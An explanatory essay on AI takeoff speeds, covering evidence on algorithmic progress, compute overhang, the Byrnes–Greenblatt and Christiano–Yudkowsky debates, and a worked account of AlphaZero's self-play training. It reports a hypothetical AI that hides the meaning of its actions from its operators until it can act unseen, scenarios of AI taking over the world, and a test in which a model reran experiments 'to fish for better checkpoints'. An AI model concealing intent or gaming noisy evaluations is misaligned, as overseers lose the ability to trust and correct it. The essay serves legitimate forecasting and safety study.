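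Recent work on language models offers more direct evidence. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) examines which discoveries made training more efficient. An earlier estimate was that better methods had reduced the computing power needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. The researchers trained small transformers with one improvement removed at a time and measured how much more computing power they needed. Most improvements reduced the computing power needed by less than a factor of two. Their effects also overlapped. All the changes since the LSTM, including the transformer itself, together reduced it by a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 predicted by multiplying their separate effects.

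The researchers then compared transformers with LSTMs at several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extending the two curves gave a factor of about 77 at 2017 computing budgets and several hundred at 2023 budgets.

| Change | Gain in efficiency at 2023 budgets | Share of total gain |
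|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352-fold | 72 per cent |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7-fold | 16 per cent |
| Everything else counted | 2.6-fold | 12 per cent |

The shares compare logarithms because the gains multiply. The second row refers to the 2022 discovery that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of data they used. The three factors multiply to about 3,360, which leaves a further factor of 6.5 unexplained. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress has come more in jumps than smoothly, with long periods of refinement between rare changes of architecture.

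This is the best evidence so far that a single idea can supply most of a decade's progress in AI methods, but it depends on a long extrapolation. The largest models in the experiments had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and a 2023 compute budget is many thousands of times larger than the experiments' budgets. Even when one idea supplies most of the progress, that progress may not come suddenly. The transformer's advantage was modest on small computers and grew as developers bought bigger ones, so most of the gain arrived over several years.

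Between changes of architecture, progress seems to come in small pieces. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes an experiment that paired the published model recipes of each year from 2019 to 2025 with the public training data of each year. Better data had cut the computing power needed by a factor of 12, and better models by a factor of only 3.7. But the comparison starts with GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that was already a transformer, so it leaves out the largest gain in the table above. It also used small models, and the article suggests that many design changes were valuable mainly because they kept very large training runs from breaking down. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by the AI trends research group Epoch AI, likewise suggests that much of the measured progress may come from better data and a handful of changes whose value grows with scale.

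METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, studied the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimated that each further improvement of 1 per cent cost very roughly $2,500 of human labour. Such a contest mostly rewards refinements to a familiar design, so it is a poor place to look for a new paradigm.

### Compute overhang

A discovery can produce a jump only if computers are ready to use it. A compute overhang is existing computing power that a new method could use at once. Its size depends on how much hardware developers were using before the discovery.

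Suppose a new method needs a hundredth of the computing power of the old one to get the same result, and keeps improving as it is given more hardware. If the largest AI project was already using all the hardware it could afford, the discovery is equivalent to a hundredfold increase in computing power. But if the old method had stopped improving on large machines, and the project was therefore using only one ten-thousandth of the hardware it could afford, the new method can use the rest too, and the discovery is equivalent to a millionfold increase.

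Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power used to train notable models has grown by a factor of 4.1 a year. At that rate, a hundredfold increase equals about 3.3 years of growth, and a millionfold increase equals about 9.8 years. So the same insight could produce a moderate advance or a jump of nearly ten years, depending on what developers had done with their hardware beforehand.

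A hardware overhang shrinks when developers continuously use more hardware. AI Impacts makes this point in reply to the argument that a larger brain is what separates humans from other apes. If extra hardware is a cheap way to get much better results, developers should already be using a great deal of it by the time they approach human-level AI. A sudden opportunity to use more hardware would need a sudden cause, such as the discovery of a single key algorithm.

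The growth of language models has left less hardware idle, but it has also filled data centres with machines that developers could switch to a new method. Astral Codex Ten notes that five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, and that developers spent most of that time scaling up, which they would not need to do again. A leading company willing to bet on a new paradigm could quickly give it enough computing power to train a model the size of a human brain.

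If nobody had thought of the transformer until 2023, but companies had still built the same data centres to train LSTMs, switching to transformers would have brought a gain of about 350-fold at once, on the extrapolation by Gundlach and colleagues. That is equal to a little over four years of growth in computing power. In reality, the gain grew along with the data centres. The scenario is unlikely for the reason AI Impacts gives: companies would hardly have spent so much on computers for a method that used them so inefficiently.

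Overhang could also affect the number of AI systems. Finding a good design for AGI probably takes more computing power than training one system, and training takes far more than running it. Whoever built the first AGI might therefore be able to run a vast number of copies immediately. AI Impacts answers that this is true of all software. A new audio player can spread to millions of machines, but it replaces one that was only slightly worse. Copying can make a jump larger only if the quality of the software has already jumped.

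An Astral Codex Ten essay argues that the existing data centres probably won't cause a jump. According to the essay, companies will have little reason to risk an unproven paradigm while larger language models keep getting better. If the improvement stops, they will spend a few confused months trying the alternatives already available, and progress will then continue from the same place at about the same rate. This seems plausible if the new method is only slightly better than the old one, but it is less convincing if the method is hundreds of times more efficient, because a company would want to use it even if language models were still improving.

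### Keeping the discovery to oneself

A simpler missing insight would be harder to keep secret. An idea that fits into a few pages can leak in a conversation, and researchers at several companies may be close to it at the same time. If any leading company could apply it quickly, as Astral Codex Ten expects, all of them might improve together.

The answer to this objection is that the discoverer may not need much time to exploit the idea. A rival who learned the secret after a month would be too late if the rise in capability took a week, but not if it took the two years that Yudkowsky also allowed for. The argument therefore depends on whether exploiting the idea takes less time than copying it. The history of the transformer offers little guidance on this, because developers were exploiting it for years.

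The findings on scale suggest that a few large companies have the advantage. Gundlach and colleagues point out that developers with bigger budgets gain more from methods like the transformer, and that such methods may look unimpressive in small experiments. A small team might therefore not recognise what it had found, or have to hand it to someone with a data centre. That would limit the number of competitors, but it does not fit the idea of an outsider overtaking the rest of the world.

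### Byrnes's "brain in a box"

*Foom & Doom 1* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, is the fullest recent version of the argument. Byrnes thinks language models will never become AGI, however large they get. He expects someone to discover a different kind of learning algorithm, similar to the one in the human brain, and to reach superintelligence soon afterwards.

Byrnes's main evidence that such an algorithm exists is the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. It consists of about 100 million similar units, each with roughly six layers of cells, and he thinks it runs more or less the same learning algorithm throughout. The instructions for the whole brain have to fit into a fairly small genome. Yet people with that one brain design have invented farming, science and computers, and can learn to pilot an unfamiliar robot within hours. Nobody knows how the cortex learns,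 so there is at least one powerful learning algorithm still to find.

One objection is that somebody would already have made the discovery. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs in valuable technologies are rare, but they do happen. For example, people could have put wheels on suitcases, or invented Bitcoin, years before anyone did.

Byrnes expects the new AI to need very little computing power. He guesses that a single gaming graphics card could train a human-level system from scratch, using a thousandth of the computing power that developers used to train language models in 2022. The overhang would then be immense, since the world's existing chips could run hundreds of millions of such systems. He also expects the step from the first impressive results to superintelligence to take very little research, perhaps 0 to 30 person-years. By his account, the same step takes millions of person-years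 in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of a fast takeoff based on language models. He expects the transition to last at most about two years, and he does not rule out that it could happen within a single training run.

This estimate is based on a difference in how the two kinds of AI learn. Language models learn mainly by imitating human text, which makes them useful early but, in his view, limits them to roughly what humans already know. A brain-like AI would have to work out almost everything for itself, as AlphaZero did in board games. Most of the difficulty would therefore come before it could do anything language models cannot, and until then it would attract little attention or money. Once it could reach human-level understanding, it could go further with more time, more speed, more artificial neurons and many copies working together.

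Byrnes's argument does not rely on recursive self-improvement, because he thinks an AI good enough to do excellent AI research would already have the general ability that matters. Improving itself would only shorten a transition that was already short. He also expects the idea to spread beyond its discoverer, and thinks tens of thousands of people or organisations could train such a system once the method was known. Such wide access would speed up the takeoff, and only a project with excellent secrecy and a long lead could choose to slow down, by months at best.

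### Greenblatt's objections

Ryan Greenblatt, also an AI safety researcher, argues in a detailed reply to Byrnes that a simple core does not imply quick development. Someone could explain the core of modern language models in about 30 pages, but getting from the basic ideas to the present systems still took many years of research.

Greenblatt also expects an inefficient version of the new method to come first. An early brain-like AI might need a thousand times as much computing power as a human brain to match top experts. Companies with huge data centres could supply that much computing power long before anyone could train a superintelligence on one graphics card. Greenblatt predicts that more than a year before that point, someone will use a large cluster to train a system that automates big parts of AI research. Making it a thousand times more efficient would then take time. This is his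 answer to Byrnes's challenge to name something that would slow progress without also making the early system unimpressive.

Greenblatt also doesn't see why developers would have to choose between the two kinds of AI. They could combine an early version of the new method with a language model, or train it partly on human text, and get useful results sooner. Byrnes replied that if a person automatically repeated whatever she heard others say in a given situation, she would understand less, because she would no longer stop and ask what they meant. He distinguishes this kind of imitation from predicting what other people will say, which is useful. Greenblatt answered that language models seem to do more than repeat, since training on miscellaneous computer code, for instance, makes them better in many other contexts.

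Another participant questioned the evidence from the brain, because evolution improves a design in steps that generally each have to be useful. If the brain's algorithm contains 20 innovations, an AI with only some of them should already work to some extent, and researchers might need a long time to find the rest. One reply was that researchers copying a brain might not find the parts in the order they evolved. Engineers developed the steam engine through many cruder machines that worked, but someone who copies a modern engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. Byrnes added that a partial version might well work but would not count as impressive until it did something language models could not.

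That reply defends his prediction, but it makes the sharpness of the takeoff depend partly on when Byrnes starts measuring. As language models improve, the new method will have to be more capable before anyone finds it impressive, so the remaining distance to superintelligence will look shorter. His estimate of the computing power needed matters more, because it is what separates his scenario from Greenblatt's, and he bases it largely on his own opinions about what the brain computes.

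In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes later responded to the research on efficiency. He finds it somewhat misleading to describe progress in language models as a long series of small improvements. To the extent that the description is true, he thinks it is because language models depend on huge amounts of data and computing power, which a brain-like AI would not. If he is right, the record of language models is weak evidence about the next paradigm, whether that record shows smooth progress or sudden steps.

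### AI as the discoverer

Language models might also find the missing insight themselves. Byrnes expects them to help human researchers only in the way other software tools do. If he is wrong, AI will already be doing much of the research when the new paradigm arrives, and the discovery could look like one more step in a process already accelerating.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a direct test by Epoch AI. The researchers took a recent human-invented training technique, in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes, and chose two AI models that had never seen the paper describing it, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They gave each model 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time and asked it to invent a method that beat a strong existing one. Fable 5 made no real improvement. Sol achieved 35 per cent of the human technique's gain on a generous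 reading, but its method slowed training. After the researchers corrected for this and left out gains from repeated runs, 15 per cent remained, and Sol seemed to have achieved even that by copying older methods.

Newer models that probably knew the technique from their training data did better, but they still fell short of the original result. Fable 5 also fell short when the researchers gave it the paper. Having the idea was not enough to obtain the gain. This is some evidence against a jump in which everything follows quickly from one insight, although it comes from only one technique, and Owen and Bye stress how fast the models are improving.

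Other tests have had similar results. The AI company Prime Intellect had several 2026 models try to improve a training procedure without internet access. None produced a fundamentally new method, and the best runs used techniques much like those in published research. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, Anthropic considers its Claude models able to do the incremental work between major paradigm shifts. On this evidence, AI is speeding up incremental research more than it is producing rare, large advances.

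Part of the difficulty is that the value of a new training method shows up only in expensive experiments with noisy results. In Epoch AI's test, both models reran almost identical experiments, so a useless method could look better by chance. Fable 5 described its own reruns as an attempt "to fish for better checkpoints".

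## The argument that weaker versions come first

A missing insight would cause a jump only if AI without it were far weaker than AI with it. Christiano thinks this is unlikely because of the way people develop valuable technologies. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argues for a gradual takeoff from roughly these premises:

1. A slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build than the full version, so somebody will probably build it first.
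2. The slightly worse version is nearly as valuable.
3. Where people expect value, they invest until the easy gains are gone.

If all three hold, the first extremely powerful AI will replace one that is only slightly weaker and has already changed the world a great deal.

Christiano illustrates the argument with a company that can raise enough money to train an AI able to take over the world. Six months earlier, he argues, it would almost certainly have been worthwhile for someone to raise half as much for an AI that could transform the world but not take it over, since that would have brought six months of enormous profits. The same applies to military power, because a rival could have spent less, earlier, on a smaller but still large advantage and used it to seize what the company had.

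### How much earlier the weaker version must come

Yudkowsky accepts that there is always some precursor, but he thinks it may come only an hour before the powerful version, as with Fermi's pile. Christiano's argument therefore depends on weaker AI arriving early enough to change the world before the powerful version exists.

A later discussion between Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky made this requirement more exact. For any AI, one can ask how long it would take to improve itself far beyond human level without human help. Christiano guessed that this time would fall smoothly, perhaps by half each year. Suppose the best AI today would need four years:

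| AI built | Time it needs on its own | Finishes |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 4 years | Year 4 |
| In year 1 | 2 years | Year 3 |
| In year 2 | 1 year | Year 3 |
| In year 3 | 6 months | Year 3½ |

The first AIs to complete a takeoff would be those that need one or two years to do it. An AI that could do it in two hours would arrive about 13 years after the one that needs two years, long after the takeoff was over. This is why Christiano expects AI to take over the work of improving AI when it becomes about as fast as humans at that work, rather than when it is already thousands of times faster.

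Yudkowsky agreed that an AI needing two years would come before one needing two hours, but not that the gap would clearly be more than two years. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, suggested that the two men disagree about what happens after AIs that are too weak to ever succeed, for which the time needed is infinite. On her account, Yudkowsky expects the time to drop from infinity to something fairly short, while Christiano expects it to drop to something long and then shrink. If the first three rows of the table said "never", the takeoff would begin in year 3 and last six months. Christiano based his guess on the general pace of hardware and software, so it can't show whether the time needed would drop this suddenly.

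### Innovations and industries

Christiano and Yudkowsky came to describe their disagreement as being about whether AGI will resemble an innovation or an industry. An innovation can come from a few people with little money, and it may surprise everyone else. In an industry, many organisations spend heavily on the same problem. They have already made the easy improvements, and further progress is fairly predictable because it is the sum of many small improvements.

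Christiano claims that technologies become more like industries as they come to matter. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane was an innovation, but aircraft had to get much better before they were important, and by then many more people were working on them. He thinks the brothers had so little competition because the first aeroplanes were not worth much.

In a follow-up discussion, Christiano, Ngo and colleagues examined the beliefs behind this claim. Christiano holds two, and either would make it less likely that a discovery requiring few resources could suddenly change the world. The first, which he is more confident of, is that making something valuable generally takes a lot of work, which a small team could not do quickly. The second is that bigger rewards generally attract more people, so a small team would seldom have a valuable problem to itself.

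By 2021 he saw deep learning as becoming a typical industry. He thought most new ideas helped about as much as a modest increase in model size. Translation, image recognition and self-driving cars had improved through long, steady effort, and he saw big jumps mainly in areas where few people worked, such as Go. He predicted that progress would become smoother as the field grew.

Nuclear weapons are the hardest case for his argument, and he calls them the outer limit of what seems plausible for AI. But he points out that the Manhattan Project took years and tens of billions of dollars. He roughly estimates that the United States accounted for about 35 per cent of the world's munitions spending. He thinks that a few more years and a few tens of billions more would have made the bomb a significant improvement in destruction per dollar, but not an absurdly large one.

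### Why value may rise more smoothly than performance

AI Impacts uses an imaginary gun to explain why investment should smooth out jumps in value. Suppose guns fire bullets at 100 metres per second, and extra speed helps only slightly until bullets pass 500 metres per second, when the gun becomes a hundred times as useful. Manufacturers could charge about a hundred times as much for such a gun, so they would keep trying to build one even if it cost nearly a hundred times as much to produce. If they succeed at that cost, the speed of the best gun jumps fivefold. But the buyer pays nearly a hundred times as much for something a hundred times as useful, so value for money barely changes.

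AI Impacts warns that this argument is theoretical and that it does not know how well the evidence supports it. Nuclear weapons fit the pattern, since their explosive power per kilogram jumped without a clear drop in cost.

The example also assumes that manufacturers know about the threshold and can reach it by spending more. If someone found a new powder that reached 500 metres per second for only twice the old cost, value for money would jump fiftyfold. A missing insight would be like that powder. Under the investment argument, such a discovery is still possible but less likely, because manufacturers with a strong reason to look for it would already have failed to find it.

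Human ability might be a threshold of this kind, if an AI slightly worse than a worker is worth little and one slightly better is worth a great deal. AI Impacts answers that people differ widely in skill and that machines do better against people at some tasks than at others, so AI would pass human workers at many different times. A related worry is that a machine must do every part of a job adequately before it can replace a person. For example, by the time self-driving cars are safe enough to be allowed on the road, they may be far better than humans at noticing bicycles. AI Impacts replies that new technology can usually help people before it replaces them, as navigation computers already help drivers. It concedes that this isn't always possible, since a human driver can't use the fast reactions of a computer that can't drive safely.

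### The 95 per cent objection

Yudkowsky mainly disputes the second premise. In his published exchange with Christiano, he argues that a precursor with 95 per cent of the technology need not have even 10 per cent of the impact. He asks which earlier paper contained all but one of the ideas behind Bitcoin and led to a currency that handled 10 per cent as many transactions a year before Bitcoin did. He knows of no earlier company with 95 per cent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's market value. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their famous aeroplane, but these were not machines that flew 80 per cent slower.

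Yudkowsky doubts that a system built with 19 of 20 insights would have most of the final system's ability. He also argues that a system nearly as able as the final one may have much less effect. He imagines an AI that can hide 95 per cent of the meaning of its actions from the people running it. It would expect them to catch it, so it would do nothing suspicious. A slightly better AI that could hide everything would be free to act.

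Christiano replied that whatever the first world-changing AI does, earlier systems will already have done practically the same thing. He has no strong view about how much of its technology those systems would contain. He expects individual projects to go from useless to useful all the time when somebody adds one missing trick. But he doesn't expect this to produce a large leap over the best existing system, because the leading projects have already made the easy improvements. A newcomer with a better method could overtake them, but he would bet on people noticing the method while its results were still slightly worse than the leader's.

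Yudkowsky's examples are better evidence for sudden jumps in technology than for sudden jumps in impact. Bitcoin had no close predecessor, but it was worth almost nothing at first and took years to become important. Amazon began as a small bookseller. The Wright brothers built their aeroplane years before aircraft mattered much. In each case, others had time to respond before the invention had large effects. Yudkowsky would answer that an AI able to improve itself might have such effects within days, which returns to the dispute in the table above.

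He also offered AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. It was good enough to start replacing other methods, which its predecessor, AlphaFold, was not. Christiano guessed in 2021 that the program's economic value was fairly small. He said he would be surprised if research produced something worth vastly more than it cost, but a tenfold return would not surprise him in a case picked because it went well. By that standard, a technical breakthrough counts against his view only if it is worth vastly more than the effort behind it.

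In the follow-up discussion, Yudkowsky compared AI projects with people. He recalled hearing in a conversation that Steve Jobs could not find anyone even 90 per cent as good as himself to take over Apple, despite being able to offer almost any reward. Yudkowsky argued that if such gaps exist among billions of people whose brains have much the same design, a leading AI project might also have no close rival. Christiano didn't accept the comparison. He would predict AI progress from past progress in AI and other technologies, where he sees gradual improvement year after year.

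### Regulation

Weaker AI might be very capable and still have little effect on the economy. Yudkowsky pointed out that scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, while testing and approval took far longer, so an AI that designed one in an hour would hardly help. He thought a self-driving car that could handle 99 per cent of situations would be almost worthless in existing cities. It would be valuable in a new city where only such cars used the roads, but he thought building regulations made that unrealistic. If weaker versions can't earn much, investors also have less reason to pay for the next small improvement, which weakens the third premise as well as the second.

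Christiano and Cotra replied that rapid growth would not begin in housing and healthcare. They pointed instead to industries that make chips, solar panels, robots and mining equipment, and to work that customers never see, such as logistics and software development. Google was already using machine learning to share out work among its AI chips. Yudkowsky thought this use would soon reach its limit, but he granted that if AI could speed up the whole process of making chips, it would contribute more to a takeoff than he usually imagined.

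Restrictions could also cause the jump that Christiano otherwise doubts. He thinks a fast takeoff is very likely if people are unwilling or unable to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to its ability, and then one day change their minds. Weaker versions would have existed before the jump, but nobody would have used them for AI research.

### Investors and secrets

The third premise holds only if people recognise a valuable opportunity in time. Yudkowsky doubted that they do so even in financial markets, where acting on good information is much easier than in AI. In September 2021, shares connected with Evergrande, an indebted Chinese property company, were falling sharply, although he had read about its troubles weeks before. He thought investors had also reacted late to Covid-19 and to the American mortgage crisis. Christiano noted that the wider market had fallen only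 1.5 per cent in the last few days, after drifting down 2.5 per cent over the previous two weeks. Yudkowsky answered that he had meant the larger swings in shares closely tied to Evergrande. The episode doesn't settle much, since a price can move suddenly either on new information or on information that traders had ignored.

Yudkowsky's stronger point is about secrets, the investor Peter Thiel's word for useful facts that people could discover but few have. On Christiano's view, nobody could spend $1 billion on the key path to AGI before anyone else had spent $100 million on it. Yudkowsky thinks important technologies often begin with one group spending far more on the key idea than anyone else has. Countries were spending heavily on military research before the first nuclear reactor, and companies were spending billions on better software before AlphaGo, but almost none of that money went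 to the idea that mattered. On this view, progress is smoother when more money is spent close to the right idea, and a field with a large total budget may still spend nothing there.

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, took this further, arguing that even perfectly rational investors can't act on facts nobody has discovered. If someone in 1800 had learned that new physics would one day allow a single bomb to destroy a city, they could have inferred almost nothing about the bomb's power from the history of steam engines and telescopes. They would have needed to study the physics. Bensinger thinks the history of other technologies is similarly uninformative about how powerful AGI will be, and would start from human beings, the one known example of general intelligence.

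The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah defended starting from history. If about one technology in twenty had a sudden, very large effect, he would give AI a 5 per cent chance of doing the same, then look for specific reasons to change that figure. Entirely new physics would be such a reason. He saw nothing comparable in AI, because he had no reason to think the human brain differed in kind from existing neural networks. Bensinger and Shah could therefore use the same method and still reach different answers, depending on whether they thought there was a missing insight.

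Individual cases may not change many minds. The essay *Continuity Assumptions* suggests that researchers' intuitions about smooth and sudden change come from a lifetime of technical reasoning, and that clever people can often reinterpret a surprising observation to fit what they already believed. Both men also made predictions about money, which are harder to reinterpret.

### The investment premise in 2026

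In 2021 Christiano estimated that the world was spending about $10 billion a year on AI research and development and $100 billion on computer hardware research. He expected these sums to grow quickly, perhaps to trillions of dollars, before AI became powerful enough to transform the world. Yudkowsky said his view nearly ruled out investment and revenue on that scale. He thought AI investment would rise rapidly mainly if AI could earn huge profits without regulators preventing it.

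By 2026 AI was receiving hundreds of billions of dollars a year. This supports Christiano's view, because weaker AI attracted this investment well before anyone had built an AI that could do everything humans can. It also suggests that regulation has not made weaker systems unattractive to investors. The comparison with 2021 is loose, however, because much of the new money pays for chips and data centres, whereas his $10 billion covered only research and development.

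Christiano had said that once companies were investing hundreds of billions, it would be hard for anyone to pull ahead, though it could still happen. He added that he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if research spending rose from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year. If spending normally doubled every year, a tenfold rise would equal more than three years of normal growth. Heavy investment therefore makes progress smooth only if it grows fairly smoothly.

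The argument also depends on what the money is spent on. Thousands of well-paid people looking for ways to improve language models are unlikely to overlook a cheap change that would make them vastly better, but their work is much weaker evidence about methods that hardly anyone is trying. Yudkowsky had listed the further assumptions that Christiano's conclusion needs: that AGI will cost something like $100 billion, that several groups will invest $10 billion first, and that the $10 billion will already buy much of the benefit. The spending of 2026 shows that the money is available, but not that it is going into the method that leads to AGI, or that a tenth of the investment brings anything like a tenth of the benefit.

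In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes expects a brain-like AI to go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent with so little research that nobody would put a weaker version to use, even inside the company that built it. If he is right, spending on language models would not prevent a jump, just as spending on TNT could not have prevented the jump in explosive power that followed the discovery of fission.

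A well-funded field, however, leaves fewer ideas untried. If companies put just 1 per cent of a $300 billion annual budget into alternatives to language models, that $3 billion a year would fund a great many small teams. To cause a sudden jump, a new method would have to look unpromising to all of those teams until shortly before it succeeded, and then need little further work. That leaves less room for a jump than Yudkowsky described in 2021, when far less money was available for unusual ideas. But the spending also builds data centres that a new method could use, so investment on the present scale probably makes a jump less likely, and larger if one comes.

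## How AlphaZero learns from self-play

In board games, AlphaZero's learning method comes close to the simple, powerful idea that the argument for a jump requires. It combines a neural network, which evaluates positions, with a tree search, which looks ahead from them. The search plays better than the network alone. Training makes the network imitate the search, so the next search uses a better network. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method for AlphaGo Zero, and AlphaZero uses nearly the same one.

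### The network

AlphaZero's network takes a position s and returns two outputs:

(p, v) = f_θ(s)

The symbol θ stands for all the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The output p gives a probability for each possible move. The output v is a number from −1 to 1 that estimates the result for the player whose turn it is, where −1 is a loss, 0 a draw and 1 a win. If draws are impossible, a v of 0.2 means a 60 per cent chance of winning. The parameters start at random values, so at first both outputs are meaningless.

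### The search

Before each move, the program builds a tree of possible continuations. For every move a from a position s in the tree, it stores three numbers:

- P(s,a), the probability that the network gave the move
- N(s,a), the number of times the search has tried it
- Q(s,a), the average value of the positions that the search has reached through it, for the player making the move

The search runs in rounds, known as simulations. Each simulation starts from the current position and goes down the tree, always taking the move with the highest score:

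score = Q(s,a) + c × P(s,a) × √ΣN / (1 + N(s,a))

Here ΣN is the total number of times the search has tried any move from s, and c sets how much the search explores. When a simulation reaches a position not yet in the tree, the program adds it and the network evaluates it once. The program then includes the resulting v in the average Q of every move on the path, reversing its sign for the opponent's moves. If the game is over at that point, the program uses the actual result instead of v. The network's estimate replaces the random games used in earlier forms of Monte Carlo tree search.

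The first part of the score favours moves that have turned out well. The rest favours moves that the network recommends, and it shrinks as the search tries a move more often. Lecture notes from Charles University (2024) introduce this approach, called an upper confidence bound, as an improvement on occasionally picking an action at random. Random exploration tries options that have already failed as often as promising ones.

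AlphaGo Zero kept c constant, but the 2018 version of AlphaZero lets it grow slowly during a search. With results scaled from 0 to 1, c starts at 1.25, reaches only 1.29 after 800 simulations and is about 5.2 after a million. This makes a very long search more likely to explore moves it has rarely tried than a constant c would. Lc0 (2018), the team behind the open-source program Leela Chess Zero, had used a constant and switched to DeepMind's growing value when the journal paper appeared.

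When the search ends, the program turns the visit counts into a new set of probabilities, π. In training, each move's probability is usually its number of visits divided by the total. Visit counts are more reliable than Q because one overoptimistic evaluation can give a move a high average, but the search keeps visiting that move only if later evaluations are also high. Silver and colleagues suggest that averaging over many positions also lets the network's errors cancel out. Conventional chess programs use alpha-beta search, which assumes best play by both sides and can carry the largest error in the tree up to the current position.

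### A small search by hand

Suppose a player has three legal moves. Move A wins a pawn, and the network gives it a probability of 0.6. Moves B and C are quieter, and the network gives them 0.3 and 0.1. Let c be 1, and let untried moves have a Q of 0.

In the first simulation ΣN is 0, so every score is 0. We assume the tie goes to A, the most probable move. The network values the resulting position at +0.2 for the player. In the second simulation, A scores 0.2 + 0.6 × √1 / 2 = 0.50 and B scores 0.3 × √1 / 1 = 0.30. The search therefore follows A again and goes one move further, to an opponent's reply that wins a knight. The network values this position at −0.6 for the player, which lowers A's average to −0.2.

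| Simulation | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Move tried | Value found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A | +0.2 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | A | −0.6 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.14 | B | +0.3 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.56 | 0.17 | B | +0.5 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | B | +0.4 |

If B keeps returning +0.4, the next five simulations also choose it. After ten simulations A has two visits, B has eight and C has none, so π is 0.2, 0.8 and 0. B has the most visits, even though the network gave A a higher probability, because the search found that A loses a knight.

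A real search can change course in the same way. In the 2018 journal paper on AlphaZero, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues follow a million simulations of one search from a game against Stockfish. AlphaZero considered pushing a pawn to c6 but eventually pushed a different pawn to d5.

### How the network absorbs the correction

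In a training game AlphaZero plays both sides, with a new search before every move. The game's result, z, is 1, 0 or −1 from the point of view of the player to move in each position. For every position, the program stores s, π and z as a training example. The network learns by gradient descent, a procedure that repeatedly changes the parameters a little in the direction that most reduces the loss, a measure of error:

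loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

The first term is small when v is close to the real result. The second is smallest when the network's probabilities p match the search's probabilities π. The third penalises large parameters, which makes the network less likely to memorise accidental details of particular games. The constant c in this term is separate from the one in the search, and was 0.0001 in AlphaGo Zero.

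Suppose in the example the network had estimated v at 0.1, and the player went on to win. The first term is (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81. The second is −(0.2 × log 0.6 + 0.8 × log 0.3) = 1.07, using natural logarithms. Without the small third term, the loss is 1.88. If training then moves the probabilities to 0.50, 0.42 and 0.08 and the estimate to 0.2, the loss falls to 0.64 + 0.83 = 1.47. A real training step would change the outputs for any one position much less, because it averages over thousands of positions.

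With more training, the probabilities might reach 0.25, 0.70 and 0.05. The next search from this position would then try B first, and could look further ahead with the simulations it previously used on A. If the program chooses moves in proportion to π, it will still play A in about one game in five. Training on the results of those games lowers the network's estimate of the position after A.

Move C received no visits, so this search would have missed it even if it were the best move. To make such oversights less likely during training, DeepMind mixes random noise into the probabilities at the current position, using one quarter noise and three quarters network output. If the noise for C were 0.8, its probability would rise from 0.1 to 0.275. AlphaZero also varies its openings by picking each of its first 30 moves at random, in proportion to visits, according to settings that a member of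 DeepMind's team posted in the online discussion *Alphazero news*. After this opening phase, AlphaGo Zero switches to the most-visited move.

### Why play can improve from random moves

An untrained network gives the search almost no guidance. But the result of a finished game is correct even if both players moved at random, and the player with more stones or pieces will have won more often than not. From many such games, the network can learn that having more stones or pieces makes a win more likely. A search that uses this rough estimate will pick moves that make captures, and the next version of the network will learn to suggest those moves. The games then become slightly better, and the network can learn subtler patterns from them.

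After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero greedily captured stones, much as a human beginner does. After 19 hours its games showed the basics of territory and influence, and after 70 hours they involved several battles at once. Ladders, sequences of captures that can run across the whole board, are among the first things human players learn, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later.

*ELF OpenGo* (2019), a reconstruction of AlphaZero for Go, found that the program learned good moves for the middle and the end of the game at nearly the same rate. One might have expected the network to learn endings first and work backwards, because only finished games have known results.

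Silver and colleagues describe the cycle as an approximate form of policy iteration, a method dating from at least 1960 that alternates between evaluating a way of playing and improving it. In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky compares the cycle to Christiano's idea of capability amplification, in which a system learns to imitate the better answers it can reach with extra computation.

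A round of training is not guaranteed to bring an improvement. Trudeau (2023) points out that AlphaZero's search needs accurate values for the positions it reaches, and that accuracy depends on which positions the network has trained on. Since every training game starts from the opening position and varies mainly in its first moves, AlphaZero explores later positions less widely. In practice, AlphaGo Zero improved smoothly, and repeated training runs of AlphaZero reached similar strength, though *ELF OpenGo* reports large swings in strength during training.

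Self-play also supplies an opponent of suitable strength at every stage. A beginner who plays only champions loses every game and can learn almost nothing from the results about which moves were better. When both sides use the same network and search, each has a fair chance of winning, so small differences in the quality of their moves can decide the game. The result of an even contest with no draws carries one bit of information, compared with about 0.08 bits on average when one side wins 99 per cent of the time.

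AlphaGo Zero had a safeguard against getting worse. After every 1,000 training steps, the new network played 400 games against the best one so far, and replaced it in generating training games only if it won more than 55 per cent of them. A network of equal strength would pass this test by luck about 2 per cent of the time. AlphaZero has no such test and always generates its training games with its latest network.

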